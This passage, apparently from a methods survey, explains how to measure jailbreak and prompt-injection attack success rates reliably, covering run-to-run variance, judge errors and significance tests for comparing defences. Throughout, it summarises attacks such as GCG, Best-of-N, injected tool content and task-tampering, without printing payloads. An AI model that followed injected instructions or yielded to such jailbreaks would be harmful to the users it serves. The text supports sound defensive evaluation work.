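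Tool names can also affect the ASR. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, replaced alarming names in Agent Security Bench with neutral ones, such as DNSPoisoning with DNSConfiguration, without changing the attacker's goal or the scoring. The ASR rose by 11.7 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A real attacker is unlikely to call a tool DNSPoisoning, so the original names probably make agents look safer than they are. But on AgentDojo, where attackers misuse ordinary tools, adding alarming words to a tool's name and description changed the ASR of GPT-4o-mini by only −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to +2.5.

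Jailbreak tests involve similar choices. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (an earlier version of their position paper), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 prompts, changing one detail of the setup at a time. A careful researcher might use any of these setups.

| Change from the reference setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Hugging Face's template for formatting the conversation instead of Meta's | 85% |
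| Looser filter on the characters the attack may use | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| Model weights stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 71% |
| No system message (the developer's standing instructions) | 47% |

The paper reports no repeat runs, so the smaller gaps are hard to interpret. If we guess that two runs of the attack would disagree on 20% of the prompts, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 3.2 points for each ASR and 4.5 points for the difference between two ASRs. Gaps of one to four points could then easily be due to chance. The 14-point gap between 71% and 85% would be about three standard deviations, and the drop to 47% would be nearly seven. Differences of this size can arise when researchers copy a rival defence's ASR from another paper instead of rerunning the defence in their own setup.

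Beyer and colleagues also object to the common practice of testing only the model's most probable reply, which conveniently removes randomness. Real chatbots usually sample their replies, and a model whose most probable reply is a refusal may still give a harmful reply in a sizeable share of samples.

### When an exact repeat differs

A private server that handles one request at a time can give perfectly repeatable results, but many evaluations cannot achieve this. Through commercial services, an identical rerun of Agent Security Bench changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. This variation masked the effect of the hash seed. Even on private hardware, two copies of the server with identical settings and the same seed disagreed on 116 of 397 InjecAgent verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B, although each copy reproduced its own verdicts exactly.

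Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable next token, does not guarantee identical output. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable. An agent that takes many steps has many chances to diverge in this way. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) traced one such case in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, where two runs of a coding agent on the same task at temperature zero shared their first 93 tokens. One run then looked for the relevant code in a single file and the other in a whole directory, and only the second solved the task.

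Agents that write out their reasoning before they act often vary more between runs. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed AgentDojo tasks up to the step at which the agent reads the injected instruction, then let it continue several times. Without reasoning, two continuations gave the same verdict in 90% to 99% of cases for most models. With reasoning, the range was 65% to 94%, though the lowest figure comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, on the banking tasks. Reasoning did not always reduce agreement. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, two continuations agreed in 77% of cases without it and 81% with it. These figures exclude variation in the steps before the agent reads the injection.

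Here too the totals varied much less between runs than the verdicts did, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.4 points. Comparing single runs could still get the direction of a small effect wrong. On the travel tasks, reasoning lowered the ASR of Qwen3-8B by 4.6 points on average, but 14% of simulated comparisons between single runs showed an increase. The variance formula gives almost the same answer. Two runs disagreed on 5% of the 107 cases without reasoning and on 32% with it, so the difference has a standard deviation of √((0.05 + 0.32)/(2 × 107)), or about 4.2 points. If the measured reduction is normally distributed with a mean of 4.6 points, it falls below zero about 13% of the time.

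Results on short tasks can vary much less between runs. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models on 150 tasks that only require calling the right functions with the right arguments. Over ten runs at temperature zero, between one and four of the 150 outcomes ever changed. The researchers also report that harmless rewording, such as removing extra spaces, caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as a rerun. That ratio is misleading because it divides a spread across individual cases by a spread across whole-run averages. When converted to changed outcomes, their figures imply that two wordings gave different outcomes on 0.9% to 3.5% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 0.1% for two reruns. Rewording changed about three times as many outcomes as a rerun for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and about the same number as a rerun for Llama-3.3-70B.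 Rewording is still worth testing, since rerunning one fixed prompt does not measure its effect.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks, in twelve configurations. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. They calculate the number of runs per agent needed to detect a true difference Δ when single runs have standard deviation σ:

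K ≥ 2(2.8σ/Δ)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent, since 2 × (2.8 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs per agent.

For a security benchmark, two runs of the undefended system are enough for a first estimate. Replacing σ² with I/(2n) turns the condition into

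K ≥ 7.8 × I/(nΔ²),

with Δ as a fraction and I averaged over the two systems being compared. With the 13.6% disagreement of Llama-3.1-8B on 400 cases, a 3-point effect needs about 3 runs per arm, a 2-point effect 7 and a 1-point effect 27. With 35% disagreement on the 117 AgentDojo banking cases, a 2-point effect would need about 59. These are planning figures, and with only two or three runs per arm some tests that average over runs cannot reach significance at all.

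An evaluation with only one task needs many more runs, because there are no other cases to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairing averages. When pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A defence tested on a single elaborate attack scenario could face the same problem.

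More runs cannot replace more test cases. Llama-3.1-8B has a mean ASR of 38.1% on 400 cases. If the cases are independent, a single run estimates the ASR for the wider population of similar cases with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Unlimited reruns of the same 400 cases would lower this only to about 2.0 points. Reruns help most when the claim is about a fixed set of cases, or when pairing has already removed much of the variation between cases.

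For small effects on Agent Security Bench, Bounite and Iklassov suggest testing the defended and undefended agents with the same random tool orders, using at least eight. One run of the 400 cases took them 0.5 to 2.4 hours on a graphics processor, so running both agents with eight orders takes 8 to 38 hours.

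## Accounting for errors by the judge

Rerunning a test averages out random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently misclassifies a certain kind of reply. Prompt-injection benchmarks partly avoid this problem by checking a recorded action, such as whether the agent called the attacker's tool. Jailbreak tests usually use a language model to classify free-text replies, and its errors can distort the attack success rate (ASR) of one defence more than that of another.

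### How errors create a gap

Let a be the true rate, the share of cases in which the attack really succeeded. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. Both groups contribute to the ASR:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50%. The judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the expected ASR based on its labels is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system's replies, and 90% and 30% on the second's. Most of the judge's errors are therefore missed successes on the first system and false positives on the second.

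With 100 prompts per system, the false gap of 14 points is about twice its standard error, so a test that treats the two sets of replies as independent would give a significant result about half the time. With 400 prompts, the standard error halves but the gap stays at 14 points, so the test would give a significant result about 98% of the time.

If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for both defences, the expected measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The judge then shrinks real differences but can't create one, so an ordinary significance test is still valid, though it has less power. The danger is error rates that differ between defences, which can't be detected from a single accuracy figure for the judge.

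False positives matter most for good defences, because nearly all attacks on them fail. If the true ASR is 2% and the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the expected measured ASR is 6.8%, and 72% of the counted successes are false. Repeated attempts make this worse. A judge that wrongly flags each harmless reply with 1% probability, independently, will flag at least one of 25 harmless replies 22% of the time. If a single flagged reply among the 25 counts as a success, the formula should use an FPR of 22%.

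### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. A first judge, StrongREJECT, screened the replies, and people labelled only those it had flagged, on a scale from refusal to full compliance. Partial compliance already counted as harmful, but only 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) reached that level. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round, but its counts are consistent with 22%.)

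Four other judges then classified a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, on which guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's own classifier scored 45% on the replies of Llama-3.1-8B to plain requests, and 58% on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Combining judges did not solve the problem, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The errors also changed the ranking of the attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, fell from the highest ASR to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

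These results are for hard cases. The sample contains only replies that one judge had already flagged. Nobody labelled the replies it had passed, so the study doesn't measure missed attacks, and the near-chance accuracies can't be used as the TPR and FPR of a whole test. The study also did not include any defences.

Judges do better on less selective samples. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, did best. It matched the human labels on 92% and 95% of the replies, with FPRs of 5.8% and 3.9%. JailbreakBench's judge matched the labels on 85.5% of the 330 replies in the second set, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. These figures imply that it flagged 55 of the 73 successes and 30 of the 257 failures, for a TPR of 75% and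 an FPR of 12%. It would give an ASR of 26% against a true rate of 22%, because the missed successes offset most of the false ones. If a defence stopped every attack, there would be no missed successes to offset the false ones, and the same judge would give an ASR of about 12%.

The FPR also depends on how an attack fails. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected replies from failed jailbreaks and measured how often six judges counted them as successes. The table shows results for five of the judges and three kinds of failure.

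| Judge | Garbled text | Request merely rephrased | Request misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 74.2% | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 36.3% | 63.6% | 22.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 11.4% | 16.5% | 38.8% |
| PAIR's judge | 15.2% | 16.5% | 11.8% |
| GuidedEval | 3.6% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Some defences make one of these failures more common. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to produce meaningless text when it encounters unsafe content. If that text resembles the garbled replies in this experiment, HarmBench's classifier would count many failed attacks as successes. This error would not affect a defence that refuses in plain words. Refusals can also mislead judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive refusals for harmful replies, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

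Huang and colleagues propose GuidedEval, the judge in the last row. It replaces the general question of whether a reply is harmful with a checklist for each of 200 requests. Each checklist names the things and steps that a useful answer would have to contain, 4.3 on average, and the judge looks for each one. When three language models each served as the judge, the variance between their scores was 82% to 83% lower than with PAIR's judge, HarmBench's or StrongREJECT. Part of that reduction is arithmetic, because an average over several yes-or-no points is less extreme than a single verdict.

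With the checklists, some jailbreaks with published ASRs above 90% also scored far lower, and the best of the ten reached about 30%. But GuidedEval's "ASR" is the average share of checklist points that a reply fulfils, so an attack that always obtained a third of the useful content would score 33%. The drop therefore reflects both fewer false positives and a change of estimand. The order of the attacks is easier to interpret. The language-model judges ranked them in a broadly similar order, while the search for refusal phrases almost reversed GuidedEval's order for the attacks that need no access to the model's internals.

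### How the judge's instructions change a ranking

The wording of a judge's instructions can change the results even when the judge model stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each prompt to grade six models' replies to HarmBench's 400 requests. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. The gap between the two models was 10 points under one prompt and 32 under another.

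The order of the models changed much less. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they agree on none, averaged 0.89 between prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96. Six models form 15 pairs, so two prompts disagreed on slightly less than one pair of models on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts, and most of the reversals involved models in the middle. When Zhang resampled the 400 requests, at least two prompts put GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 in opposite orders in 84% of the resamples. Two close models have many chances to switch order across 12 prompts, so the 84% is better evidence of how close these models were than of how often any two given prompts would disagree.

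Most of the instability came from the 100 copyright requests, where the rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts. It varied by at most 5.4 points in any other category and not at all for harassment. When categories are weighted by their number of requests, copyright can account for up to 9.9 points of variation in the overall rate, and the other six categories together for no more than 2.7. It is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and a benchmark without copyright requests would probably be much less sensitive to the prompt. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt is most accurate.

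### Correcting the rates

Hand-labelled replies make it possible to estimate the judge's errors and remove them.

1. Draw a random sample of replies under each defence. Have people label them without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the defence.
2. For each defence separately, estimate the TPR as the share of real successes that the judge flagged, and the FPR as the share of real failures that it flagged.
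3. Solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

4. Calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty of all three measured rates.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula in step 3 to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. For step 4, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

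Var(a) = [ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − a)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here n is the number of replies behind the ASR, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. The labelled replies must not be among these n. Judging more replies reduces only the first term, so the number of labels soon limits the precision. With an ASR of 30%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, even with unlimited judged replies. For small samples, they add one success and one failure to the counts behind the TPR and the FPR, so that a judge with no observed errors doesn't appear perfect.

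Suppose researchers test defences A and B on 500 requests each. They label 100 replies per defence and compute the ASR from the judge's verdicts on the other 400.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's ASR on 400 replies | 30% | 20% |
| Real successes among 100 labelled replies | 25 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 22 (TPR 88%) | 16 (TPR 80%) |
| Real failures among 100 labelled replies | 75 | 80 |
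| Of these, flagged by the judge | 9 (FPR 12%) | 4 (FPR 5%) |
| Corrected rate | 23.7% | 20.0% |

For A, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.12)/(0.88 − 0.12) = 0.237. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent, the raw gain of B over A is 10 points with a standard error of 3.0 (p = 0.001). The corrected gain is 3.7 points with a standard error of 6.9 (p = 0.59). The estimate falls because the judge flagged more of A's failures and missed more of B's successes. The standard error rises because the labels give only rough estimates of the TPR and FPR. The corrected interval runs from −10 to +17 points, which includes both zero and the original 10, so the data are too weak to establish the gain or rule it out.

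### A more efficient use of the labels

The inverted formula uses the labels only to learn about the judge, although 25 successes in 100 replies are also direct evidence about defence A. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses them for both purposes:

corrected rate = share of successes among the labelled replies + λ × (judge's ASR on the other replies − judge's ASR on the labelled replies).

The weight λ comes from the data. If the judge is useless, λ approaches 0 and the estimate relies only on the human labels. λ grows as the judge's verdicts follow those labels more closely. In the example, the best values are about 0.53 for A and 0.60 for B.

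| Method | Gain of B over A (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 10.0 | 4.0 to 16.0 |
| Inverted formula, error rates treated as exact | 3.7 | −4.2 to 11.6 |
| Inverted formula, error rates estimated | 3.7 | −9.7 to 17.1 |
| Human labels alone | 5.0 | −6.6 to 16.6 |
| PPI | 4.5 | −4.3 to 13.2 |

The full inverted formula gives a wider interval here than the 200 human labels would give without any judge. PPI gives a narrower one.

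Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, built PPI versions of nine common significance tests into a software package called evalstats. The PPI versions had false-positive rates close to the intended 5% across 2,046 simulated scenarios per test, none with a real difference, while tests on raw judge scores often had far higher rates. In one set of simulations, tests on raw scores gave false positives about 37% of the time even when the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on yes-or-no verdicts, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance over all replies together, so it can be high even when the errors fall mainly on one side of a comparison.

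Arawjo also gives an example with real data, using 860 essays on four topics. Trained raters had given the topics almost equal scores (p = 0.47). The average score of six language-model judges had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters, but a test on the raw judge scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019). With 30 human-scored essays per topic, the PPI version of the test gave p = 0.31. Across 300 random selections of the human-scored essays, it found a significant difference 5.0% of the time.

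How much a judge helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo considers a judge worth using from a ρ² of about 0.4, where it has the same effect as increasing the number of human labels roughly 1.5 times, and not worth using below 0.2. In the example, ρ² is 0.51 for A and 0.56 for B, and using the judge is equivalent to increasing the 100 human labels per defence to about 168 for A and 182 for B.

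Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, and evalstats does not report results with fewer than 15. Those numbers are too low for strong defences, because if the true attack success rate is 5%, a sample of 30 contains no successful attack about one time in five. For a paired comparison, people must label the replies to the same requests under every defence. For yes-or-no verdicts, Arawjo has validated only two of the nine tests, both t-tests, and evalstats can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs.

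### When correction makes matters worse

The inverted formula divides by TPR − FPR, so it becomes unstable as the two rates approach each other, and it has no solution when they are equal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports an average accuracy of about 57%. If that were measured on equal numbers of successes and failures, TPR − FPR would be only 0.14. Dividing by 0.14 multiplies the noise in the ASR by about seven, and any uncertainty about the error rates adds to that.

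*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a judge's errors reversed a comparison between two models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. That judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The inverted formula with separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. PPI correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true value.

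The worst result came from using one set of labels for both models. Sharing labels halves the labelling, and Lee and colleagues show that the inverted formula stays valid when the true rate changes but the judge's error rates don't. In Fiedler's test the error rates did change. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind (interval −49 to −19), which was less accurate than the uncorrected verdicts.

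Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR − FPR differs between the systems, but warns that finding no difference is not enough to justify shared labels. For example, TPR − FPR is 0.6 for both of the systems of Chouldechova and colleagues, so they would pass this check. But correcting both with the average rates, a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, would give 38% and 62%, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. Researchers should therefore compare the TPR and the FPR separately.

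Adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at the labelled replies also undermines the correction, because the judge will then make fewer errors on those replies than on the rest. Arawjo advises tuning the judge on a different set. If ρ² is still below 0.2 on the study's own labels, the remaining choices are to analyse the human labels alone or to improve the judge and validate it again on new replies.

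## Testing two defences on one benchmark

Even when the verdicts are accurate, the right test for a difference between two defences depends on how much of the data the experimenter has. A published table usually contains only totals. A results file adds the verdict on each case, and repeated runs show how much those verdicts vary.

### Totals only

Suppose an attack succeeds on 5 of 100 prompts against defence A and on none of 100 against defence B. Fisher's exact test takes the five successes as given and asks where they would fall if the defences were equally good. Any of the 200 cases would then be as likely as any other to be a success, so the probability that all five are among A's hundred is

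(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 0.030.

The opposite result, with all five among B's hundred, is just as likely, so p = 0.059. With six successes against none, p = 0.029. On 100 prompts each, a defence that blocks every attack is therefore significantly better than a rival only if at least six attacks got past the rival.

In the guardrail tests by Wang and colleagues, 10 of 100 GCG attacks got past Llama Guard, 2 got past WildGuard, and none got past GuardReasoner on inputs. Fisher's test gives p = 0.033 for Llama Guard against WildGuard, but p = 0.50 for WildGuard against GuardReasoner.

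Fisher's test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% for any sample size, and the rate is far lower when there are few successes. If two defences both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 2%, comparing them on 100 prompts each gives a false positive about once in 200 experiments. This strictness reduces the test's power to detect real differences. For the earlier example of 20 successes against 12, it gives p = 0.18, compared with 0.12 from the normal approximation. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also finds the test overly conservative, especially in small samples.

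### Intervals for rates near zero

A p-value does not show how large the true gap might be, so a paper should also report confidence intervals. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the measured ASR, so the interval has zero width when no attack succeeds. If the true ASR is 2%, that happens in about 13% of tests with 100 prompts, so nominal 95% intervals contain the true ASR only about 87% of the time. At a true ASR of 1%, they contain it about 63% of the time.

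The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate. It keeps every rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). For k successes in n cases, solving for θ gives

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If k successes are observed, the 95% interval contains every success rate at which the probability of k or more successes and the probability of k or fewer are both at least 2.5%. The upper limit of 3.6% for zero successes in 100 cases, calculated in the first section, is a Clopper-Pearson limit.

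| Successes in 100 | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.0% to 3.7% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 12 | 5.6% to 18.4% | 7.0% to 19.8% | 6.4% to 20.0% |

*Don't Use the CLT* tests these methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. The Wilson intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should at every size, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative. For safety claims, the upper limit usually matters most, and the two methods give almost the same one, so Clopper-Pearson guarantees coverage with little loss of precision there.

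Newcombe's hybrid method combines two Wilson intervals into one for the difference. If p, l and u are a defence's measured rate and its lower and upper Wilson limits, the interval for the gain of B over A runs from

(p_A − p_B) − √((p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)²)

to

(p_A − p_B) + √((u_A − p_A)² + (p_B − l_B)²).

For 5 successes against 0, this gives an interval of 0.3 to 11.2 points. The interval just excludes zero even though Fisher's p is 0.059, because Fisher's test is stricter. Experimenters should decide which method to rely on before the runs.

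### Paired verdicts

When both defences face the same prompts, the exact McNemar test can use the case-by-case outcomes. It is the coin-toss calculation from the first section, where 10 prompts beat only A, 2 beat only B, and p was 0.04. If m prompts have different outcomes under the two defences, and x of these favour the same defence (x being the larger share), then

p = 2 × [C(m, x) + C(m, x + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2^m.

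Five changed cases can never give a significant result at the 5% level, since even a split of 5 to 0 has p = 2/32 = 0.0625. Six are enough if all go the same way (p = 2/64 = 0.031). *Breaking the Assumptions* finds the same limit in defences that take a majority vote over altered copies of a prompt. With fewer than six copies, even a unanimous vote cannot establish at the 5% level what the majority would be.

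The table shows the most even split that is still significant for different numbers of changed cases.

| Changed cases | Most even significant split | p | Gain on 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 6 points |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 7 points |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 | 8 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 | 10 points |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 0.033 | 16 points |

The more cases on which the two defences give different results, the larger the gain must be to reach significance. Random variation between runs increases the required gain further, because it adds differing cases in both directions. Pairing also adds almost nothing when one defence has a perfect score. With 5 successful attacks against 0, all five differing cases must favour the same defence, and McNemar's p of 0.0625 is almost the same as Fisher's.

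### How many prompts a comparison needs

For two separate samples with true rates p₁ and p₂ and an average rate p̄, the number of prompts per defence for 80% power at the 5% level is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

By this calculation, telling 10% from 5% takes about 435 prompts per defence. Fisher's test needs about 475 because it is more conservative. Of the four jailbreak benchmarks whose sizes appear in the first section, only AdvBench, with 520 requests, is large enough.

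For paired verdicts the requirement depends on ψ, the share of cases whose outcome differs between the defences:

n = [1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − (p₁ − p₂)²)]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Pairing helps most when the better defence stops some of the attacks that beat the other and lets no new ones through. ψ then equals the difference between the rates. Pairing doesn't help if the outcomes under the two defences are unrelated.

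| True ASRs | Prompts per defence, unpaired | Prompts, paired (best case) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 12% | 330 | 95 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 | 155 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 905 | 310 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,320 | 785 |

As defences get stronger, the number of prompts needed to tell two of them apart soon exceeds the size of any common jailbreak benchmark. A new defence that cut the attack success rate from 2% to 1% would be a real advance, but a test on 100 or even 500 prompts would probably not detect it.

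### Resampling the cases

McNemar's test needs one verdict for each defence on each case, and it assumes the cases are independent. Many evaluations instead have several attacks on each task and several target models, which a bootstrap can handle without a special formula. For 100 prompts that both defences faced, a paired bootstrap works as follows.

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100, with replacement. Some will appear more than once, and about 37 will not appear at all.
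2. For each drawn prompt, take the verdicts under both defences, and calculate the gain over the whole draw.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 10,000 gains.

In the example where 10 prompts beat only A and 2 beat only B, the bootstrap gives a range of about 1 to 15 points, close to the formula's result. Its advantage is that step 2 can use any calculation, such as an average over attacks or models.

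A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of related cases in step 1. *Beyond Instruction Override* uses it for a benchmark of task-tampering attacks, which corrupt the agent's current task instead of giving it a new one. In one case, a buyer in a refund dispute cites a false policy to get a larger refund. Each of the 90 cases has up to 19 versions of the attack, 1,433 in all, and each of five models faced every version once. Each of the 10,000 draws picks 90 cases with replacement and keeps all the attacks for each one. The software then calculates each model's ASR and averages the five. All defences use the same draws, so the differences between them are paired.

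| Defence | ASR (95% interval) | Change from no defence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% (13.3 to 21.1) | |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% (12.0 to 19.4) | −1.4 points (−2.3 to −0.6) |
| Progent | 15.4% (11.5 to 19.6) | −1.6 points (−4.0 to +0.6) |
| Sandwich | 10.4% (7.2 to 13.9) | −6.6 points (−8.3 to −5.1) |
| DRIFT, injection removal only | 6.6% (4.8 to 8.5) | −10.4 points (−13.3 to −7.8) |

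Spotlighting marks off text that comes from tools, and Progent restricts which tool calls the agent may make. Progent's measured gain is slightly larger, but only Spotlighting's interval excludes zero, because its effect varied less from case to case and its average is therefore more precise. The separate intervals for both defences overlap almost completely with the interval for no defence, which is why Arawjo recommends reporting intervals for paired differences.

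Treating the 7,165 attacked runs per defence as independent would have given a different answer for Progent. Comparing the 1,106 successful attacks against Progent with the 1,221 against no defence gives p = 0.009. But each case contributes about 80 verdicts, and these tend to agree. Judging by the width of the bootstrap interval, the undefended ASR is only about as precise as an estimate from 360 independent runs.

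These intervals apply to new cases of the same kind, with the five models held fixed. They include random variation that affects each case separately. Because each attack was run only once, they don't include variation that affects a whole run, such as that from the hash seed in Agent Security Bench.

### When a bootstrap is too optimistic

A bootstrap resamples only the observed outcomes, so if an attack failed on all 100 prompts, it fails in every resample and the interval has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT* finds that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples, for both single rates and paired differences. Arawjo warns against using them with fewer than 100 items.

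In a cluster bootstrap, the number of clusters matters more than the number of verdicts. If the cluster averages are roughly normally distributed, the interval from 90 clusters is about 98% as wide as it should be. The figure is about 82% for the ten scenarios of Agent Security Bench and 63% for five attacks. With so few clusters, it is better to calculate one difference per cluster and then either use a t-interval, as in the earlier example of five attacks, or flip the signs of those differences at random. The 90 cases of the task-tampering benchmark are probably enough for its main results, but this is less certain for CaMeL, the defence with the fewest successful attacks. Its ASR of 1.3% is based on 90 successes in 7,165 runs, and those successes may come from only a few cases.

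### Repeated runs and the worst case

The sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. Bounite and Iklassov got conflicting estimates for this defence on Llama-3.1-8B, with 4.5 points under one hash seed and 1.8 points under another.

The comparison has only two runs per system, so it uses a margin test that assumes the worst about the seed. Between the two seeds, 59 verdicts changed without the defence and 44 with it. The margin is the sum of the two as a share of the 400 cases, (59 + 44)/400, or 25.8 percentage points. An effect passes only if it exceeds the margin with both seeds. Each changed verdict can move the difference between the two attack success rates by at most 1/400, so another seed can't reverse an effect larger than the margin unless it changes more verdicts than these two did.

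The sandwich defence falls far short of passing this test. The defence that wraps a warning around the user's task passes on Mistral-Nemo-12B, where it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 26.2 and 25.1 points, both above the margin of 6.2.

The test can also reject effects that are almost certainly real. On Qwen3-32B, the sandwich defence lowered the ASR by 18.5 and 16.0 points, while the undefended ASR varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. Both reductions were smaller than the 21.0-point margin, so the effect failed the test. This strictness makes sense when the author of a defence might have tried many seeds and published the best result, or when a fixed choice such as the sorting rule pushes most verdicts the same way. It is unnecessary when the experimenter has drawn the seeds at random. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an effect is real either, because other seeds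 may change more verdicts than the two tested.

### Randomisation tests over runs

If the experimenter can run each system several times, the observed difference in ASR can be compared with the differences chance would produce. Bounite and Iklassov gave every run its own random key, which shuffles the tools in each case. Six defended and six undefended runs produce twelve ASRs. If the defence had no effect, any six of the twelve would have been equally likely to be the defended group.

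There are C(12, 6) = 924 ways to assign the labels. For each assignment, the test calculates the difference between the two groups' average ASRs, and p is the share of assignments with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The smallest possible p is 2/924, or 0.0022. With four runs per group it is 2/70, or 0.029, and with three it is 0.10, so three runs per group cannot give a significant result.

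The test requires independent random keys and otherwise identical conditions, including the same code and either the same server or interchangeable ones, but the cases don't have to be independent. The result applies to these 400 cases under other tool orders. To make a claim about new cases, the experimenter should average each case's verdicts over the runs and then compare the averages case by case, or scenario by scenario if the cases are clustered.

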